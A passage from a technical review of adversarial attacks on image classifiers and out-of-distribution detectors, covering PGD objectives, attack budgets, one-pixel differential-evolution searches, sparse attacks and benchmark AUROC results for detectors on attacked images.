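The gradient of the energy score with respect to the logit $z_c$ is the softmax probability $p_c$, so an attack that raises an outlier's energy score mainly raises the logits that are already largest. An attack on maximum softmax probability must widen the gaps between the top logit and the others, which need not raise the energy score. If an attack changes logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, −4 and −4, the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99, but the energy score falls from 2.41 to 1.51. The lower score makes an energy-based detector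 more likely to flag the outlier.

For the Mahalanobis score, the attack on an outlier pulls its features towards the nearest class mean. The score's gradient with respect to the features is $-2\,\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$ for the nearest class c, and backpropagation turns it into a gradient with respect to the pixels. The nearest class can change from one step to the next. The attack on an in-distribution image pushes its features away from the nearest class mean.

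Chen and colleagues attacked the fuller detector of Lee and colleagues, which combines the scores $M_\ell$ from several layers into one estimated probability of being in-distribution:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x) + b\right)}}$$

Here the $\alpha_\ell$ are learned layer weights, not step sizes. PGD increases $q$ for outliers by raising $-\log(1-q)$ and decreases $q$ for in-distribution images by raising $-\log q$. The attack omits the small noise the detector adds to its input, so it targets a slightly simplified version of the detector.

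Attacks on detectors with a different design need their own objectives. ATOM, for instance, is a classifier with an extra class for outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attack it by perturbing outliers to lower that class's probability and in-distribution images to raise it.

A detector can look more robust than it is if the attack's objective doesn't match the detector's score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn of this for Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a second distance, measured from the training data as a whole. Their attack changed the entropy of the softmax probabilities, although Relative Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on those probabilities directly. The attack still lowered the detector's AUROC considerably, which shows that the detector is vulnerable but not how vulnerable it is.

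Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the effect of attacking the classifier instead of the detector. They tested OSAD, a defence whose developers had attacked only the classifier, by perturbing in-distribution images from CIFAR-10. PGD on the classifier's loss reduced accuracy to 42% but left the AUROC at 0.813, close to the 0.827 for unaltered images. PGD on the detector score reduced the AUROC to 0.544 and left accuracy at 78%.

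### Too few steps or too small a budget

Stopping an attack too early also makes a detector look more robust than it is. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD with between 1 and 100 steps on three defences and measured the damage by AUROC. Ten steps were enough for two of them, including OSAD, but the third, their own ATD, needed 50. ATD was also the most robust of the three, so testing all three with ten steps would have exaggerated its lead. In their main comparison, they used 100 steps against ATD and ten against the others.

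The budget can change the verdict as well. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on PGD images, with maximum softmax probability as the detector score, their results on outliers were:

| Budget for the attack on outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.735 |
| 4/255 | 0.564 |
| 8/255 | 0.442 |

The detector does slightly better than guessing at 4/255 and worse at 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using budgets as small as 1/255, and argue that images still look the same to people at 8/255. A budget can also be too large to test robustness. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

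These are the settings of several studies that attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers or detectors. The last column gives the farthest a pixel value could travel if no projection stopped it:

| Attack | Budget | Steps | Step size | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, strongest attack | 8/255 | 20 | 2/255 | 5ε |
| Chen and colleagues | 1/255 | 10 | 1/255 | 10ε |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, most defences | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 2.5ε |
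| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ATD | 8/255 | 100 | 0.2/255 | 2.5ε |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 8/255 | 40 | 0.5/255 | 2.5ε |

In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.5/255, which exactly follows the 2.5 rule for a budget of 8/255. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, from 2026, used a smaller budget of 2/255.

### Flat scores

More steps don't help PGD where the gradient is zero. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, which is also zero there, so if the score is completely flat around the starting point, PGD never moves. It returns the original image plus some random noise, and the detector looks robust because it flags that image.

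Bitterwolf and colleagues explain how this can happen. Their networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If every unit in a layer receives a negative input, the whole layer outputs zeros, and a slight change to the image has no effect on later layers. An accurate classifier is unlikely to be flat throughout the box around an in-distribution image, but this is quite possible around an outlier.

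On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues had trouble attacking detectors trained to keep the top probability provably low around outliers. Their main attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein that selects its step sizes automatically. They gave it 500 steps and five random starts for each image. With a budget of 0.3, the random start alone often moved the image into a flat region, where the attack got stuck. They therefore limited the random changes at the start to 0.01, but this was not enough because most of the outliers were themselves in flat regions.

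They then added another attack, which first raises the image's contrast as far as the budget allows. Pixel values above 0.7 become 1, and all others fall by 0.3 but not below 0, so 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 become 1, 0.2 and 0. In their experience, such images were more likely to have a usable gradient.

From there the attack takes 200 steps with backtracking, starting with a step size of 0.1. If a step doesn't raise the top probability, the attack undoes it and halves the step size. If it does, the attack increases the step size by 10%. Without backtracking, a single large step could easily move the image into a region with no gradient.

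For each detector, Bitterwolf and colleagues also used the most successful altered images from attacks on all the others as starting points. They then kept the highest top probability that any attack reached for each outlier. One detector, CEDA, looked much more robust when they left out these transferred images. Leaving them out had a very different effect on Outlier Exposure, which has a very similar training objective, so it is hard to predict from the training method which detectors need the extra attacks.

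Even with these remedies, Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated some detectors. An attack can show that a detector fails, but it can't rule out a worse change. For one of their MNIST detectors, with pictures of clothing as outliers, the attacks lowered the AUROC only to 0.965, but the mathematical guarantee was only that it would not fall below 0.780, so the true worst case could be anywhere between the two.

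Attacks that don't use the detector's own gradients provide a useful check. If they do more damage than PGD, flat or misleading gradients have probably held PGD back. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran this check on their own CIFAR-10 detector, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers:

| Attack on the outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.857 |
| PGD on the detector | 0.679 |
| PGD images made for another detector (ATD) | 0.783 |
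| Square Attack, a search without gradients | 0.784 |

PGD did the most damage, so there is no sign that it got stuck, although a stronger attack might still exist.

AutoAttack provides some of this variety by combining four attacks, including a form of Auto-PGD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe it as keeping whichever result causes the highest loss. On ATD, switching from 100 steps of PGD to AutoAttack barely lowered the AUROC on attacked outliers, from 0.862 to 0.861 for the CIFAR-10 version and from 0.739 to 0.737 for the CIFAR-100 version. A well-tuned PGD attack was nearly as strong as AutoAttack on this detector, but the starting points could matter much more on a detector with flat regions like those on MNIST.

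## How does a one-pixel search produce them?

PGD spreads a small change over every pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, concentrated the whole change in one pixel. Their attacker chooses one position in the image and one new colour for it, and the colour may differ from the original by any amount. If t is the class the attacker wants the classifier to choose, the problem is

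$$\max_{\delta}\; p_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_0 \le 1$$

An attacker who will settle for any wrong label can instead minimise $p_y$, the probability of the true class. This is a non-targeted attack.

A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ colours (256 levels each of red, green and blue), so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. A classifier that handled 10,000 images a second would need about 20 days to try them all on one photograph. At 227 by 227 pixels, the size Su and colleagues used for ImageNet, there are about 865 billion.

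### Why gradients are little help

PGD can rely on the gradient because each step moves a pixel value by only a level or two. A one-pixel attack needs a much larger change. Su and colleagues' successful attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers changed each colour value by an average of between 123 and 145 levels out of 255.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a limit on the resulting error. Let m be the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when m falls below zero. If the colour of pixel i changes by v, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gradient $g_i$ predicts a change of $g_i^{\top}v$ in the margin. The error of this prediction satisfies

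$$\left|\Delta m - g_i^{\top} v\right| \le \frac{\lambda_i \lVert v \rVert_2^2}{2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel's colour does. The bound grows with the square of the change. For a change of 8/255 in each colour value, it is about 1,000 times smaller than for a change across the full range.

The pixel's position is also hard to search because it can't be changed gradually. To move the change one pixel to the left, the attacker has to undo it completely and make another of full size. The gradient at the original image ranks the pixels poorly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared such rankings with the true effect of changing each pixel, partway through attacks that could change several. The correlation was 0.00 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and between 0.11 and 0.28 on nine networks trained to resist attacks.

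Gradients did somewhat better at choosing the colour. If each of the three colour values must be 0 or 255, a pixel has eight possible colours, so a random guess has a 12.5% chance of being the most damaging one. The signs of the gradient gave the most damaging colour 23% of the time on the ordinary network and 26% to 36% of the time on the nine others.

### Differential evolution, step by step

Su and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a general search method that Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997. It needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by recombining them. Here each candidate is a list of five numbers: the column and row of a pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. The search has these steps:

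1. Create 400 random candidates. Every position is equally likely, and the colour values come from a bell curve with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.
2. Apply each candidate to a fresh copy of the image, run the classifier and record the candidate's fitness, such as the probability of the target class.
3. For each of the 400 candidates, now called parents, combine three randomly chosen members of the population into a child.
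4. Run the classifier on each child's image. If the child has better fitness than its parent, it takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations.

The search stops early if it reaches a set probability threshold. In the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images, it stopped when the target class's probability rose above 50%. In the non-targeted attacks on ImageNet, it stopped when the true class's probability fell below 5%.

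The standard formula for a child is

$$x_{\text{child}} = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

where r1, r2 and r3 are the three random members and F is a scale factor, here 0.5. Su and colleagues printed a plus sign inside the brackets instead of a minus. They printed it again a year later in a follow-up on five-pixel attacks, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, but there they also describe the step in words, as adding the scaled difference between two candidates. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, as an example with invented candidates suggests:

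| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| r2 | 15 | 18 | 250 | 60 | 30 |
| r3 | 11 | 22 | 210 | 100 | 50 |
| Child, with the minus sign | 14 | 18 | 220 | 20 | 80 |
| Child, with the plus sign | 25 | 40 | 430 | 120 | 130 |

With the plus sign, the child is at row 40 of an image with 32 rows and has a red value of 430, when the maximum is 255. Such out-of-range values would be common, because in a population with an average row of 16 and an average red value of 128, the children would average 32 and 256.

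The difference between r2 and r3 also sets the size of the steps. While the candidates are scattered over the image, r2 and r3 are usually far apart, so the children land far from r1. Once many candidates have gathered around one promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search samples that area more closely. Each child competes only with its own parent, so a single good candidate can't quickly take over the population.

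Many versions of differential evolution include crossover, which gives the child some of its parent's numbers. The 2017 attack left this out. In the follow-up, Su and colleagues tried nine combinations of crossover rates for position and colour. All the success rates were between 70.9% and 72.3%, and the highest came from the version with almost no crossover. The 1.4-point gap amounts to only seven of the 500 images, so crossover probably made no difference. They suggest that a damaging colour works only at a particular position, which would make it pointless to inherit one without the other.

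*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) found that moving a successful change to a random pixel almost never changed the label, but moving it to a neighbouring pixel often did. This helps the search, because a child that lands close to a vulnerable pixel can already have better fitness than its parent. The number of vulnerable pixels varies widely between images. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a digit classifier pixel by pixel, found one vulnerable pixel out of 784 in an image of a 2, and 47 in an image of a 7.

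### The results from 2017

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks of the time: an all-convolutional network, Network in Network and VGG16. They took most of their images from a version of the test set on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It contains 300,000 images, some of them rotated, blurred, clipped or speckled with bad pixels. They then repeated the attack on the original test set. The table gives the share of images whose label changed:

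| Network | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random search | Original test set | Average evaluations, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% | 20,000 |

On ImageNet, the attack changed the labels that AlexNet, a network from 2012, gave to 16.04% of images. It needed 25,600 evaluations on average, each a run of the classifier on one altered image. The test used only 150 images, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

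The random search repeatedly changed a random pixel to a random colour. It fooled the all-convolutional network on half the Kaggle images, so pixel changes that fool this network must be quite common. It is less certain how much differential evolution adds. Su and colleagues state that both methods had 80,000 evaluations, but 400 candidates over 100 generations give only about 40,000. They also describe the random search as making 100 attempts per image. If it had only those 100 attempts, the comparison favours differential evolution.

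The success rates on the original test set are a third to a half of those on Kaggle images. Su and colleagues attribute this mainly to the original set's cleaner photographs, which the networks classify more accurately and with more confidence. The choice of images probably matters too. In the Kaggle experiments, they included photographs that the network had already mislabelled, and counted any change from the network's own label as a success. On the original test set, they attacked only correctly labelled images. The network was often nearly undecided about the images it mislabelled, so their labels should be easier to change.

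The two experiments also counted success differently. For each Kaggle image, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, and counted a success if any of them worked. The figures for the original test set come from a single non-targeted attack on each image. This difference seems to explain little of the gap, because the nine-attack method gave similar results on the original test set (22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%). However, those targeted searches were smaller, with 300 candidates and 50 generations. Su and colleagues also modified the networks slightly between the experiments, so the exact effect of each difference is unknown.

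The lower figures are the better guide for a classifier working on ordinary photographs. On the original test set, changing one pixel was enough to create adversarial images from at most about a third of the images, which doesn't support Su and colleagues' remark that it is enough for most natural images.

### Aiming the search at a detector

Attacking a detector only requires changing the fitness function. The fitness is the detector score S for an outlier and −S for an inlier. The search succeeds when the score crosses the detector's threshold.

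Suppose an energy detector accepts images that score at least 9, and a picture of a house number scores 7.1. One candidate changes a pixel near the centre to dark red, which raises the score to 7.4. Its child instead changes a pixel two columns away to orange, which raises the score to 7.9. The child replaces its parent, and the search continues until a candidate reaches 9 or the search hits its generation limit.

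The black-box one-pixel search needs only the detector's scores, so the same code works on maximum softmax probability, Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance. It can also attack a detector with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. Differential evolution is less likely than PGD to get stuck where the score is flat, because its candidates change different pixels by large amounts and only one candidate has to alter the score. If no single-pixel change can alter the score, all the candidates tie and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

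Much the same happens if the detector outputs only whether it accepted or flagged the image. Every candidate then scores equally badly until one succeeds, so the search is little better than random guessing.

The search is also slow. With 40,000 evaluations for each image, a test on 1,000 outliers can take 40 million runs of the detector. Ten steps of PGD on the same outliers take 10,000 runs, each with a gradient calculation. The search's success rates against classifiers don't predict how often it would beat a detector, because an image can be close to the border between two classes but far from the detector's threshold.

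### One-pixel attacks since 2017

A more recent test gives similar results on ImageNet. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, ran one-pixel attacks with several search methods on 1,000 images. These are their success rates:

| Search method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
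| Differential evolution | 15.4% | 11.1% | 7.1% |
| Consensus-based optimization | 15.0% | 11.0% | 7.5% |
| One candidate with random jumps | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Natural evolution strategy | 1.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

Consensus-based optimization also keeps a population of candidates, but pulls them towards an average that gives the best ones more weight. It performed about as well as differential evolution. The third method keeps a single candidate and occasionally makes very long jumps. Half of its successes came within 18 to 28 queries, but it failed on most of the images where the two population methods succeeded.

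The natural evolution strategy estimates a gradient from small random changes and follows it. Its poor results fit the argument that gradients help little here, but its settings may also have contributed. Roith and colleagues' standard setting for the random changes is 0.001 of the image's width, which is less than a quarter of a pixel on an image 224 pixels wide. Most samples would therefore have fallen on the same pixel and given no information about the others.

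Roith and colleagues allowed 40,000 queries per image for AlexNet and 10,000 for the others, so AlexNet's higher figures don't prove it is the weakest of the three networks. Successful runs of differential evolution on AlexNet took 3,871 queries on average, far fewer than the 25,600 evaluations in 2017. One likely reason is that the 2017 search continued until the true class's probability fell below 5%, even if the label had already changed.

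All three of these networks date from 2015 or earlier, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, October 2026) covers 32 studies, most of which attacked convolutional networks on small images such as those in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. These networks slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Morshed and colleagues suggest that this might dilute the effect of a single pixel, but none of the 32 studies tested this.

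Morshed and colleagues could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers they had shortlisted for their review, so it may omit relevant results. They also warn against ranking attacks by their published success rates, because the studies used different datasets, networks and search settings.

They consider the one-pixel attack a limited threat in practice. An attacker who controls the digital file can set a pixel exactly, but blur, sensor noise and changing light can easily spoil the effect when the system uses a camera. Resizing or compressing the file can also remove it. They see the attack mainly as a way to find weaknesses in a model. This suits detector testing, where the researcher controls the file and wants to know how much a very small edit can move the score.

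### From one pixel to a few

Attacks become much more effective with a few more pixels. In Su and colleagues' original experiments, allowing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.7% to 86.5%. Their follow-up allowed five pixels but penalised large colour changes, and it changed AlexNet's labels for 31.9% of ImageNet images, about twice the share for one pixel. *Pixle* (2022) reports that, on somewhat newer networks, the evolutionary attack with five pixels fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on 64.7% of images and an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 47.7%. Larger images are not always safer, since the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on only 21.0% of images from Tiny ImageNet, which are smaller than ImageNet's.

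Two later methods have largely replaced differential evolution when the budget is more than a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes both as local searches, which start from a random set of changed pixels and keep revising it:

- **Sparse-RS** swaps some of the changed pixels for others at random and gives each new one a random extreme colour. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It needs only the classifier's outputs.
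- **Sparse PGD** uses gradients to adjust both the choice of pixels and their colours. It accepts every step, including those that make the attack worse.

The usual test runs Sparse-RS and two versions of sparse PGD on each image and counts the classifier as fooled if any of the three succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, introduces a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, meant to replace all three. At each step, it restores some of the changed pixels and picks others to change. It picks the new pixels at random, with better odds for those the gradient ranks highly, and uses the signs of the gradient to choose their colours. It then runs the classifier and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixel twice.

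The next table shows the share of test images that the network still labelled correctly after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had sparse adversarial training, meaning they were trained on images attacked with sparse PGD.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | All three combined | Gradient-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
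| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse adversarial training | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, a variant of that training | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet transformer, adversarial training | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Across 18 such tests, the new attack was significantly stronger than the combination in eight and within one percentage point of it or better in 17. On CIFAR-10, it was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running all three attacks in full. Checking each swap is its most important feature. When it accepted every swap, as sparse PGD does, the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. The new attack needs gradients, though, so an attacker who can only submit images still has to use Sparse-RS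 or an evolutionary search.

These experiments include a transformer, XCiT, but every attack on it was allowed to change at least 20 pixels, so they don't show how transformers respond to a one-pixel change. With a 20-pixel limit on ImageNet, XCiT still classified 44.6% of images correctly after the gradient-guided attack, compared with 10.5% to 20.3% for three convolutional networks. All four networks had been adversarially trained. The transformer's design may have helped, but the networks also differed in how they were trained and in their accuracy on unaltered images.

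### What a failed search proves

When a one-pixel search fails, the image may have no damaging pixel, or the search may have missed one. With 40,000 evaluations on a CIFAR-10 image, the search tests at most one in every 430,000 possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues expected a larger population or more generations to raise the success rate.

The November 2026 experiments measured how much an attack gains from more steps or a second random start. An earlier version of the gradient-guided search, run for 10,000 steps on the variant of sparse adversarial training, left 58.0% of images correctly labelled. Running it twice from different random starts reduced this to 55.8%, and one run of 23,000 steps reduced it to 55.3%. The choice of attack can matter far more. A researcher who tested the first kind of sparse adversarial training with sparse PGD alone would have reported that 75% of images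 stayed correctly labelled, although Sparse-RS could reduce this to 35%.

Only an exhaustive search can show that no one-pixel change will fool a network. *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported such a search on small black-and-white images, where a pixel could only be changed by flipping it. Searching by optimisation, as Su and colleagues had done, did not work on these images. Flipping every pixel in turn produced a complete list of damaging changes and showed that all five networks were vulnerable, although they classified every unaltered image correctly. Damaging pixels were rarer in larger images.

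An exhaustive search of a colour image is practical if the attacker considers only the eight extreme colours. Roith and colleagues point out that this takes about 400,000 queries for an ImageNet photograph, and that a cleverer search makes sense only if it needs fewer. A CIFAR-10 image takes only 8,192 queries, about a fifth of what differential evolution may use. If a detector still flags an outlier after each of the 8,192 changes, no single pixel of an extreme colour can get that image accepted, though a pixel of an intermediate colour might.

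## Do detectors notice images altered to fool the classifier?

An attacker who alters an image to fool the classifier can ignore the detector. The detector may still flag the image if the alteration happens to lower the image's score. Whether a detector should flag such images is disputed, but the studies in this section count flagging them as correct. An AUROC of 1 therefore means that every unaltered image scores higher than every attacked one.

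### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

In 2024, Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors from OpenOOD. The classifiers they attacked included a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, another for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. PGD and FGSM had a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The other two attacks work under different limits:

- **DeepFool** has no fixed budget. It treats the border between two classes as flat and moves the image straight towards the nearest border, so the image usually ends up only just across it.
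- **Masked PGD** changes only a randomly placed square, 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR images and 60 by 60 on ImageNet. Within the square it can change the pixels by any amount, so people can see the result.

These are the shares of images on which each attack succeeded:

| Classifier | PGD | FGSM | Masked PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 68.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100% | 92.0% | 88.1% | 100% |
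| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.97% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 100% |

The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10. The first two columns repeat Zhang and colleagues' results on natural outliers for the same type of network.

| Score | Near outliers | Far outliers | PGD | FGSM | Masked PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.436 | 0.811 | 0.747 | 0.869 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.396 | 0.810 | 0.738 | 0.847 |
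| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.692 | 0.821 | 0.750 | 0.858 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.845 | 0.792 | 0.699 | 0.796 |

On PGD images, maximum softmax probability, energy and nine of the other detectors do worse than guessing. The result for maximum softmax probability agrees with *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, which used a smaller budget.

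Mahalanobis distance separates PGD images from unaltered ones about as well as it separates near outliers, but its FPR95 is 0.478. Lorenz and colleagues describe this figure as the share of attacked images accepted, but in OpenOOD, which they built on, FPR95 is the share of unaltered images rejected. Under either definition, the detector misclassifies nearly half of one group at that threshold.

The results for DeepFool are very different. Maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the 16 detectors, has the highest AUROC on these images and does almost as well as it does on near outliers. The likely reason is that DeepFool stops near the border between classes, where the classifier is unsure, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss. The result isn't due to DeepFool being a weak attack, since it fooled the classifier every time.

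The choice of attack can therefore decide which detector looks best. Lorenz and colleagues advise against testing with FGSM because it is weaker than PGD. Their results support this advice, because with FGSM alone, energy would have seemed slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10.

### Larger gaps on ImageNet

The differences are more extreme for the ImageNet classifier:

| Score | PGD | FGSM | Masked PGD | DeepFool |
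|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.222 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.106 | 0.638 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.484 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.900 | 0.492 |

On PGD images, the unrounded AUROC for energy is 0.0012. In random pairs of one unaltered image and one PGD image, the PGD image has the higher energy score in all but about one pair in 800. Energy separates the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 0.999 on PGD images and lower it to 0.256 on FGSM images. Nine of the 16 detectors have AUROCs below 0.01 on PGD images.

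Mahalanobis distance detects PGD images almost perfectly but does no better than guessing on DeepFool images. Lorenz and colleagues credit the two detectors based on this distance with partial detection of PGD, FGSM and masked PGD images on ImageNet. This is generous, because the ordinary version has an AUROC of only 0.529 on FGSM images and Relative Mahalanobis distance has 0.510 on masked PGD images, both close to guessing. No detector has an AUROC above 0.655 on DeepFool images.

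These two detectors also stand out on CIFAR-100, where only they have an AUROC above 0.5 on PGD images. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.842 on those images, but only 0.513 on FGSM images and 0.525 on DeepFool images.

### Natural and attacked images on the same network

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested natural outliers and attacked images on the same two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Their benchmark, BROAD, also includes computer-generated images, corrupted photographs and photographs that show objects from more than one class. They ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.05 (almost 13 brightness levels), which is about three times what Lorenz and colleagues allowed on ImageNet.

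The natural outliers include iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, and ImageNet-O, whose creators selected unaltered images that a ResNet-50 confidently mistakes for ImageNet classes. The Mahalanobis figures in this table use only the network's last layer:

| Network and score | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | PGD on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability | 0.883 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
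| ResNet-50, energy | 0.906 | 0.418 | 0.185 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 0.632 | 0.845 | 0.882 |
| ViT, maximum softmax probability | 0.964 | 0.823 | 0.266 |
| ViT, energy | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.252 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis distance | 0.996 | 0.943 | 0.785 |

PGD images are not always harder to detect than natural outliers. On the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance detects PGD images much better than iNaturalist photographs, and maximum softmax probability detects them slightly better than ImageNet-O images. These results fit Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion that detectors do well on attacked images or on natural shifts, but rarely on both. On the ViT, however, Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three scores in every column.

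### Any alteration, or only the errors?

Guille-Escuret and colleagues scored each detector in two ways. In the first, it has to flag every altered image, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. In the second, it only has to separate images that the attack caused the classifier to mislabel from their unaltered originals. They also showed each network images made for the other one, many of which changed nothing. Here are the ResNet-50's accuracy and the AUROCs of two scores:

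| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Softmax, any alteration | Softmax, errors only | Mahalanobis, any alteration | Mahalanobis, errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 0.308 | 0.381 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| PGD on the ViT | 68.1% | 0.580 | 0.719 | 0.468 | 0.463 |
| AutoAttack on the ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 0.822 | 0.941 | 0.744 | 0.810 |
| AutoAttack on the ViT | 43.2% | 0.736 | 0.922 | 0.663 | 0.739 |

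The PGD images made for the ViT had little effect on the ResNet-50, whose accuracy on unaltered images is 74.2%. A detector of any alteration must flag all of these images, including the many that caused no error. Maximum softmax probability ranks tenth of 17 individual scores at detecting any alteration, but first when only the misclassified images have to be flagged. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that the relative performance of the methods is remarkably consistent between the two settings, which is true of their averages but not of this case.

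Part of the improvement arises because the errors-only setting includes only unaltered images that the classifier labelled correctly, and these tend to have higher top probabilities. Even without an attack, maximum softmax probability separates the ResNet-50's correct predictions from its errors with an AUROC of 0.863. The errors-only figures are therefore useful for catching mistakes, but they overstate how well the score detects an attack.

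Some of the attack figures look doubtful. An overview table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy under its own PGD attack as 39.3% instead of 2.2%. The lower figure is more plausible, because PGD reduced the ViT's accuracy to less than 1%. AutoAttack includes versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much, yet the ViT's accuracy under it was still about 51%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues kept whichever of AutoAttack's four results gave the most confident wrong label, which doesn't explain why so many labels stayed correct. Their AutoAttack results may be a poor guide to those from a properly tuned version.

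They also tried combining detectors. They computed eight scores for each of 45,000 held-out ImageNet images, kept the images the classifier had labelled correctly, and fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to their scores. The combined detector flags an image if its set of scores is unlikely under this mixture, even if no single score is unusual. With the eight scores chosen for the ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.892 on PGD images made for that network, but only 0.553 on those made for the ViT. Averaged over all five kinds of shift, it reached 0.739, compared with 0.719 for the best single score, but each prediction took about 11 times as much computation.

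### Ten to a hundred changed pixels

Masked PGD can change 64 pixels of a CIFAR image, all in one square. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) used sparse PGD to change 10, 20, 50 or 100 scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 images. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, detected the attack every time at all four pixel counts. However, it judges batches of images, not single ones, so this result isn't comparable with the AUROCs above.

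The method compares a batch Y with a set X of images known to be unaltered, using two statistics. The first measures how widely the images' features are spread. It uses a similarity that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If s(Z) is the average similarity between two different images in a set Z, then

$$V(Z) = 1 - s(Z), \qquad \text{VD} = \big(V(X) - V(Y)\big)^2$$

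If the average similarity is 0.30 in the reference set and 0.45 in the batch, VD is (0.70 − 0.55)², or 0.0225. The second statistic, PCD, measures sensitivity to noise. The method adds random noise to each image several times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. It then combines the statistics, with weights that account for any overlap between them.

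To set the threshold, the method pools all the images, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the original statistic is higher than 95% of those from the random splits. This limits false alarms to about 5% of unaltered batches.

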